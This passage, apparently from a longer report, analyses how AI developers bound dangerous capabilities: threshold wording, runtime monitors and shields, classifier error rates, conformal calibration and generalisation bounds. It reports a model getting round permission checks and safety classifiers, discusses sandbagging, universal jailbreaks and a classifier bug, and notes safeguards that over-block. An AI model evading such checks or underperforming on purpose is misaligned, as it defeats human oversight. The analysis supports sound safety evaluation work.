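The Mythos tests also show how testing a stand-in can understate a model's danger without any sandbagging. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with the helpful-only version because it refuses less. Anthropic suspects that this version has somewhat worse judgement and plans somewhat more overconfidently than the final model, so it may be less dangerous in the respects that the verdict depended on. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its verdict, but with slightly less confidence.

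Much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "upper bound". Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluators can bound everything a model might do with any future tools or training, while Clymer offers a bound only for a fixed deployment. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart agree with Clymer that evaluators can rule out a danger if they are better than the attackers at finding it, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of that standard.

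Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Clymer about models that act on their own. They argue that a misaligned model might use abilities that no evaluator can elicit, and that nobody can train a model to reveal a superhuman skill without examples of it. Clymer considers how well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question. Clymer's view is more convincing for skills that people can recognise and grade, because a person can spend a week judging what a model did in five minutes. Barnett and Thiergart have the better argument about skills beyond human understanding, and Clymer also sees no reason to expect training to bring those out.

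### How developers word their decisions

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and decide for each new model whether it has reached them. The wording shows which kind of bound they believe they have:

| Model | Threshold or risk | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | Critical cyber capability | "cannot rule out" |
| GPT-6 Astra, at release | Critical cyber capability | "meets our Critical threshold" |
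| Claude Mythos 5.1 | help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | "conservatively treated as having" the capability, like earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | help with novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | "does not cross" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | automation of AI research | "no significant end-to-end acceleration" |

OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule this level out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra reaches it. The first statement means only that OpenAI had no upper bound on Astra's capabilities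 below the threshold, whereas the second is a lower bound, which successful tests can establish.

Concluding that a model does not cross a capability threshold requires an upper bound on what it can do. A model has the CB-2 capability if it can replace the scarce specialists that even a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon. Anthropic bases its verdict that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold on weaknesses that testers observed. The model accepted poor plans, made unrealistic estimates, sometimes misreported the literature, and rarely had new ideas. Better prompts and tools reduced some of these failings, but the lack of ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort.

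That is decent evidence about misuse in the near future, since attackers would probably struggle with the same weaknesses. Anthropic adds that even experts find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. This suggests that amateurs would do worse, but also that the testers may have missed some of what the model can do.

The thresholds are vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the November model, Mythos 5.2, stays below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above. In a 16-hour exercise, no team using the model scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz doubts that such gradual gains would give a clear warning before a model became dangerous.

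Anthropic gave two reasons for saying that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross its threshold for automated research. It saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress due to AI, and the model wasn't close to being able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. In November, Mowshowitz reports, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again decided that its new model hadn't reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Because the estimate includes values below and above 2, it supports a finding of "cannot rule out" better than one of "does not cross", though it doesn't affect the argument about replacing researchers.

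Google has added a lower tier of thresholds, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "Tracked Capability Levels". These lead to an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This buffer allows for some error in the tests, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the early signs and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, or that the two may appear together.

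These documents use "conservative" in both senses described earlier. Anthropic uses it to mean assuming that a model has a capability it may lack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls most risk evaluations "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks". It also concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

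In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes evaluations of this risk, including expert testing, virology tasks and trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire biological weapons.

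The decision put the burden of proof on showing safety. If a developer acts only on a demonstrated capability, any failure to elicit that capability can cause it to miss a danger. If it acts unless it can rule the capability out, an inconclusive test leads to safeguards that may be unnecessary. A sound verifier likewise treats "unknown" as a warning. The rule still depends on the developer's standard for ruling a capability out, and a developer that is too confident in its tests will still miss dangers.

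Sixteen months later, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses CB-1, which covers much the same ability for chemical and biological weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does, with safeguards that include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic also restricts access to some biology research abilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1 that could serve both medicine and weapons, although it has concluded that neither model crosses CB-2.

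OpenAI similarly began preparing safeguards for Astra before it had determined whether the model was Critical. That warning turned out to be correct. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for the release.

Such precautions also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same research can help or harm. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether any of them had stopped a real danger.

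Anthropic also varies the safeguards by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls restricted access a rational hedge for a developer that can't put an upper limit on the capabilities others will elicit. It also recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, together with the prompts, tools and training budget used to obtain them, so that others can see what nobody has tried.

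## Monitoring a running system

Developers release models whose dangerous abilities they can't rule out, so they also watch the models in use. A *monitor* is a program or model that observes a running system and raises alarms. Its task is much easier than a verifier's because it checks only the current run, not every possible run. But the runs it checks under-approximate the behaviour set, just as test runs do, so a lack of alarms proves nothing about runs that didn't take place.

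A lack of alarms is not evidence about runs the monitor didn't watch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't cover the contractor chats for 11 months, so the lack of alarms from those chats gives no information about whether they were harmful.

A running monitor can still miss behaviour it doesn't recognise. Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company. The *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this monitoring found the model getting round permission checks or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, always to finish a user's task. That figure is a lower bound because it leaves out any cases the monitoring missed. The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term deception, but Anthropic takes the model's skill at acting covertly as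 weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Three verdicts on one run

*Runtime verification* checks a run against an exact specification while the run unfolds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, write their specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about the order of events in a run that may go on forever. The monitor has seen only the beginning of the run, so its verdict depends on all the ways in which the run could continue:

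- *violated*, if no continuation satisfies the rule
- *satisfied*, if every continuation satisfies it
- *undecided*, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Suppose an AI agent must not send any email until a person approves, and the approval must eventually come. If the agent sends an email first, it has broken the rule, whatever happens later. If the approval comes first, the agent has satisfied the rule for good. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "undecided".

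A definite verdict is never wrong about the run, as long as the monitor records the events correctly. Errors can arise when someone has to act on an "undecided" verdict. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading because it must count an undecided run as either a pass or a failure. Counting it as a pass can miss a violation, and counting it as a failure can raise a false alarm.

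Some rules allow only one of the definite verdicts, and some allow neither:

| Rule | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a backup | yes | no |
| The agent files its report at some point | no | yes |
| No email before approval, and approval comes at some point | yes | yes |
| The agent becomes idle again and again, forever | no | no |

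A monitor can never reach a verdict on the last rule, because however long the agent has been busy, it may still become idle, and however often it has been idle, it may stop becoming idle. Bauer and colleagues call a rule *monitorable* if, after any beginning, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. They tried to build monitors for 97 specifications that engineers had written for real applications. For 43 of them, the monitor could only return "undecided". Adding a deadline often solves the problem. If the agent must become idle within ten minutes of starting each task, the monitor can detect a violation when the ten minutes are over.

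Monitoring works for some rules that are not of the "never" kind, although many people believed otherwise. Suppose each step of a run carries the label A, B or C, or no label, and consider a rule that a run satisfies if all its steps are A, or if a C occurs and every step before it is A or B. The monitor can report that the run satisfies the rule if a C comes before any unlabelled step, and that it breaks the rule if an unlabelled step comes first, so the rule is monitorable. But an endless series of As satisfies the rule, an endless series of Bs breaks it, and the monitor returns "undecided" forever in both cases. A run that never sets off the alarm may therefore have broken this rule, whereas it would have obeyed a "never" rule.

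Monitorability is a yes-or-no property, and later work tries to get more information from the undecided cases. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) uses a finer scale of verdicts to distinguish degrees of violation.

A monitor that examines each run separately cannot check some other rules. To check whether a chatbot's medical advice depends on the user's religion, for example, a monitor must compare conversations that differ only in that respect. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call properties that relate several runs *hyperproperties* and cite special methods for monitoring them.

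Bauer and colleagues' monitors report a violation as early as the rule allows. For the rule about backups, that is when the agent deletes one, which is too late to prevent the deletion.

### Shields and the Simplex architecture

To prevent a violation, a monitor has to predict what the system could do next. The *Simplex architecture* does this with two controllers. One, which might be a large neural network, performs well but hasn't been proved safe. The other is a simple backup that engineers can verify, such as one that brakes in a straight line. Before each step, a decision module uses reachability analysis to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach if the first controller keeps running. It lets that controller continue only if the backup could still keep the system safe starting from any state in the set. A *predictive shield* applies the same check to single actions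 and replaces those that fail it.

Suppose a driverless car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second, and a shield checks it every half second. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second each second on a dry road and half that on a wet one, so the car needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road and 20 on a wet one. It also travels 5 metres between checks. A shield that can't tell whether the road is wet must therefore start braking as soon as the wall is less than 25 metres away, even though 15 metres would be enough on a dry road.

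The enclosure may also be too loose. If the calculation gives a stopping distance of 24 metres when the worst true value is 20, the shield brakes at 29 metres. Braking between 25 and 29 metres is unnecessary on any road, and a tighter calculation would avoid it. Braking between 15 and 25 metres is unnecessary only on a dry road, and avoiding it requires information about the surface. Because a shield intervenes whenever the enclosure includes an unsafe state, both the loose calculation and the missing surface information make it intervene too often.

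In return, the shield offers a guarantee that other monitors don't. Suppose the backup can keep the car safe at the start. The shield permits a step only if this will still be true afterwards, and otherwise the backup takes over while it still can. Repeating this argument for each step proves that the car never hits the wall. The shield observes only one run, but the proof covers every possible run of the car and shield together because the shield changes the behaviour set instead of just observing part of it.

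The proof depends on the equations of motion, the sensors and the backup. The shield must also finish its calculation before the next step, so it may have to use a looser enclosure than a slower tool would find. Nobody has equations that would enclose the consequences of a chatbot's reply.

Some language models nevertheless have a similar arrangement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry that set off a classifier to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users still got an answer, so a false alarm was less annoying than a refusal would have been. This arrangement lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee safety, because the switch depends on a learned judgement about the request rather than on a set that contains everything that might follow, and nobody has proved the older model safe.

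### Many alarms for a rare danger

A learned classifier scores how harmful each case looks and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold only trades misses against false alarms, so it matters how many cases are harmful and how many are harmless.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

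| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, although the monitor gives the right answer in 99.9% of conversations. (A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right in 99.999%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide.) The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are really dangerous, which is only one in 100,000 here. If π is the base rate, t the share of harmful cases caught and f the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

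πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless conversations, instead of one in 1,000. A higher base rate also raises this share. Running the same monitor on only 10,000 conversations, including all 100 harmful ones, would produce about 10 false alarms, and about 90% of all alarms would be real.

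The five misses are harder to study than the 10,000 false alarms. A developer can review the alarms and count the false ones, but the misses are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers would need to read about 4.5 million of these, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. Developers therefore estimate miss rates from attacks that they or their testers stage, which may differ from real attacks.

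### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm costs F if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Staying quiet costs M if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice if

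(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the monitor should raise an alarm whenever

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad.

In the example, a conversation that triggers an alarm has a 0.94% probability of being harmful. Acting on alarms is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about one in two million. If a miss is more than about two million times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to block every conversation.

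*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them so that people could use the model for everything else weeks or months earlier.

Anthropic later cut these blocks by about 85%. It rewrote the rules that define harmful and permitted biology, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can reduce both false blocks and misses, whereas changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and ambiguous research requests. However, the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification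 and how much from a smaller safety margin.

The threshold should also change when the monitored model changes. A more capable model can do more harm, which raises M and lowers the threshold. For example, the *System card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because of the model's greater skill in that area. A less disruptive response to alarms lowers F, which also lowers the threshold, so a monitor that hands requests to another model can use a lower threshold than one that refuses them.

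The formula requires a correct p, and a classifier's score may not be the true probability of harm. If only 1% of cases scored 0.2 are harmful, comparing the score with the threshold gives the wrong decision. The costs are also guesses, especially the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Error rates of deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the classifiers that guard its models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on conversations that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The main worry was a *universal jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field.

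Anthropic tested two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. It invited 405 people to get the first version to answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but this version refused far too many harmless requests. The second version, meant for practical use, refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that weren't in its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but it wasn't the version tested in those 3,000 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bug bounty for the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

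The software around a classifier can also fail. One apparent success in the tests came from a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. In the table, a *serious weakness* is an attack that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute use is relative to the first system.

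| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check of prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

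The clearest result is the saving in computation. A *probe* is a simple formula applied to activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the last system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement used by other developers.

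The evidence that the last system also misses the least is weaker. If it had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but testers learn from their failures. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The number of weaknesses per attempt isn't a miss rate either, because one weakness can be used in many harmful conversations.

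Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% refusal rate as covering harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries, harmful or not. The difference hardly matters if harmful queries are rare. If 100 of 10 million queries are harmful, a 0.05% rate means 5,000 refusals, of which at least 4,900 are false alarms. The often-quoted drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's improvement, because the comparison system with the older design refused only 0.073% of queries.

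These classifiers have to score a reply while the model is still writing it, which creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a chance of about one in 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd value isn't enough to block a reply.

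Alarm rates also vary between users. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards responded in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tried to test the model, every run of a benchmark called ProgramBench fell back to the older model. The average can be low even when alarms are frequent for users whose work resembles what the classifier is looking for.

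Published catch rates are just as specific. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, which is little evidence of how well it blocks others. Before the June release, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

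### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold that limits one kind of error with a stated probability. It works with any classifier, however crude. To limit misses, a developer collects n harmful cases not used in training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm for any case scoring at or above it.

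Suppose a new harmful case comes from the same source as the n old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order (leaving ties aside). The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the lowest k places, so

probability of a miss = k / (n + 1).

With 99 harmful cases and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the bound on the chance of missing a harmful case is 5/100, or 5%. With fewer than 19 cases, even the lowest score is too high a threshold to guarantee 5%, so the monitor would have to flag everything. A guarantee of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, which may be hard to find for a rare danger.

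The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the developer might have collected. With any one set, the true miss rate will typically be a couple of percentage points higher or lower. The 5% is also an average over all kinds of harm. If a tenth of the harmful cases concern poisons and the monitor misses half of those but catches everything else, it still meets the guarantee.

Calibrating a classifier on harmful cases limits misses but not false alarms. If its scores were random numbers, this procedure would still keep misses at 5%, but it would do so by flagging about 95% of all conversations. A developer can instead calibrate on harmless cases to limit false alarms, but then nothing limits the misses. Keeping both error rates low requires a classifier that separates harmful from harmless conversations well.

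The argument no longer holds if new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose the scores of harmful cases were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 during calibration, which puts the 5% threshold at about 0.525. Later, people phrase harmful requests in ways that get lower scores from the classifier, now spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. The monitor then misses a quarter of them. Its output doesn't reveal the change, because the number of real alarms falls a little, as it would if fewer people were making harmful requests.

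A change in the base rate alone does not raise the monitor's miss rate. If harmful requests become ten times as common but look the same as before, the monitor still misses 5% of them, and a larger share of its alarms are correct.

Even when no one is trying to deceive the classifier, error rates measured on one source of data may not carry over to another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same thresholds gave refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038%. The rates fell in this case, but they could as easily have risen. These measurements were also for harmless conversations, which developers have in much larger numbers than harmful ones.

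Developers can recalibrate with recent cases or, if they know how the mix of cases has changed, give more weight to the kinds that have become common. Both need labelled examples of the new harmful cases. Developers get few of these from the monitor, because the harmful cases it misses look like ordinary conversations.

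## When a cautious bound says nothing

A monitor calibrated on fewer than 19 harmful cases can guarantee a 5% miss rate only by flagging every conversation. The guarantee holds, but the flags no longer distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. Similarly, a *vacuous bound* is true but rules out nothing that people hadn't already ruled out before the analysis. For example, a proof that a system fails at most 100% of the time is vacuous, because no failure rate can exceed 100%.

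A *loose* bound is far from the true value but still excludes something, and it may be all the user needs. A bound can also be tight and still too weak to change a decision. Suppose a buyer will accept a system only if it fails in less than 1% of uses:

| True failure rate | Proved upper bound | The bound is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | vacuous |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | loose, but good enough |
| 2.9% | 3% | tight, but too weak for the buyer |
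| 0.1% | 3% | loose, and too weak for the buyer |

The buyer sees the same 3% in the last two rows. A better analysis would show that the system in the last row is acceptable, but not the one above it, which fails too often.

Cautious bounds often become vacuous because many small worst cases add up or multiply. This happens when reachable sets grow until they include every state, or when layer-by-layer bounds widen in deep networks. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and each has a 0.2% chance of failing. Adding these chances gives an upper bound of 200% on the chance that at least one part fails. If all the parts always fail together, the true chance is only 0.2%.

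### Searches that find nothing

A search for failures can be just as uninformative when it finds none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden flaw, and a search would find the flaw, if it exists, with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the flaw is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw, and let d be the chance that testing would reveal the flaw if it existed. If testing finds nothing and d is 95%, the probability of a flaw falls to 1.2%. If d is 1%, it falls only to 19.8%. If no test contains the phrase that triggers the flaw, d is 0 and the probability stays at 20%. Evaluators who can't say how good their elicitation is don't know d, so they can't say how much a clean result should reassure them.

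Random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in 10 million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes sampling as "essentially useless" for estimating probabilities well below 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

### What 100,000 clean tests prove

The earlier example of 300 clean tests follows a general rule. If a system fails on a share p of uses, the chance that it passes n independently chosen tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when

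p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean tests, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

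The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. A developer could accept 30,000 failures if they were misspelt words, but not if they were working recipes for a nerve agent. To be 95% confident that a billion uses have at most a 5% chance of containing even one failure, a tester would need about 58 billion tests with no failures, which is far more than anyone can run.

If one of the 100,000 tests fails, the limit rises from 3 to about 4.7 in 100,000. The developer can't restore the old limit by fixing the fault and rerunning the same tests. The repair was made to pass them, so they are no longer a random sample for the repaired system.

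All of this assumes that the tests resemble use. Suppose 1% of uses are of a kind the tests never included. The clean tests provide no evidence about these uses, so all of them might fail, and the limit for a billion uses rises from 30,000 failures to about 10 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that data from a trial release can partly correct this mismatch, but not if people's use changes over time. Attackers also look for inputs that testers didn't try.

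### Generalisation bounds

The 3/n rule applies only to tests that played no part in building the system. Training data don't qualify, because a model could memorise them and still fail on everything else. A *generalisation bound* gives an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source, based on its error on the training data and a measure of how much it could have memorised.

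One such measure is the length of the shortest description of the model that anyone has found. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the standard formula. If a description of L bits is enough to reconstruct the model, and the training data are n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on the n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training uses the data to select a model, so the bound has to hold for every model that could have been selected. Each model with an L-bit description therefore gets a share δ/2^L of the permitted failure probability δ. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ/2^L and solving for ε gives the square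 root in the formula.

A network with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has an L of 4 billion. It would need about 140 billion independent examples to bring the square root down to 0.1. Older theories measured how many different patterns a type of model could fit, and they usually gave vacuous bounds for large networks too. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to how many parameters these networks have.

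In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes theory, in which training produces a probability distribution over networks. The bound depends on how far this distribution is from one fixed before training, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. Their guarantee applies to networks whose weights are drawn at random from the trained distribution.

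Language models posed a further problem, because the usual measure of their error has no maximum. A model that gives a token zero probability has an infinite loss if that token appears. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) smoothed the predictions to avoid this and trained models in a highly compressible form. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion parameters.

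Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, point out that these bounds became vacuous for models with billions of parameters, and that the compressed models they applied to wrote poor text. They found a way to count tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which makes n far larger. This allowed much milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

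Qiu and colleagues shortened the description further by describing the training instead of the finished weights. A student model writes candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher model selects some of them. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the list of selections can repeat the training. Recording each selection takes few bits if the student and teacher already agree, however many parameters they have. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the resulting bound gets tighter as the models grow. But it covers only the student, not the teacher. It also covers only average next-token prediction error, and a model can predict ordinary text very well and still give dangerous instructions once in a million conversations.

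*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers, describing only the changes from the pretrained model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) do the same for *judges*, models that classify another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges to four collections of labelled replies.

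The bound was vacuous in every case with LoRA, a common method for adapting a model by training a small set of added weights. On the largest collection, which has about 300,000 examples, the LoRA changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Even 0.8 million bits add 0.96 to the error in the formula above. Lamb and colleagues' most compressed method can describe the changes in as few as 80 bits, which add about 0.01. It gave error bounds between 16.9% and 22.6% on that collection, although the compressed judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

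These bounds are far from vacuous, but they are too weak for most monitoring. They count misses and false alarms together, so if fewer than 16.9% of replies were harmful, a judge that approved every reply would satisfy even the tightest bound. The bounds also stop applying if the developer changes the monitored model or its instructions, or if users start sending different prompts.

A separate test set often gives a tighter guarantee. Setting aside 30,000 of the 300,000 examples would put the true error within 0.7 percentage points of the test result, with 95% confidence. In the smallest collection, setting aside 200 of the 792 examples would give a margin of about 9 points, while the formula adds about 20 points even for the shortest descriptions. Lamb and colleagues argue that their method leaves all the scarce examples available for training, and that a test set doesn't show why some judges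 generalise better than others.

### Guards that assume the worst plausible theory

Generalisation bounds limit average error, but a guard has to judge each action. To do so with a guarantee, it needs a world model, and nobody knows which one is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping many theories of the world and trusting the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. They compare this to a committee of experts, exactly one of whom has the correct theory. The average of their estimates of harm may be too low, but the highest can't be below the correct one.

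The guard updates the probability of each theory as data come in, then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let w be the correct theory's initial probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct theory always remains in the plausible set. As long as it does, the highest estimate of harm in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action at every step.

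Suppose the guard is considering an action and has three theories left:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.99% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.01% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 0.12%. With α = 1%, theory C is excluded and the bound is 0.2%. But if the correct theory started with a probability of one in 1,000 and the developer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005%. Theory C is then included, which raises the bound to 90%, so the guard blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δw (0.005% here). The result is 1,800%, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

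The guard blocks everything if, for every action, at least one plausible theory predicts too much harm. More data usually eliminate bad theories, but they can't eliminate one that matches the correct theory's predictions about everything the guard observes. Suppose a theory agrees with the correct one except that it predicts that every action causes harm no sensor records. If it starts with 1% of the correct theory's probability, it stays at 1% however much data the guard collects. That ratio is far above α, so the theory stays in the set and the guard never permits anything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

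One experiment tested the guard on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The payouts depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which makes 1,024 theories, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high. With α near 0, the guard rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few levers and the machine exploded often. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%, which makes the guard overcautious. A larger α let the player do more, but the guard then usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

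### The price of never accepting an error

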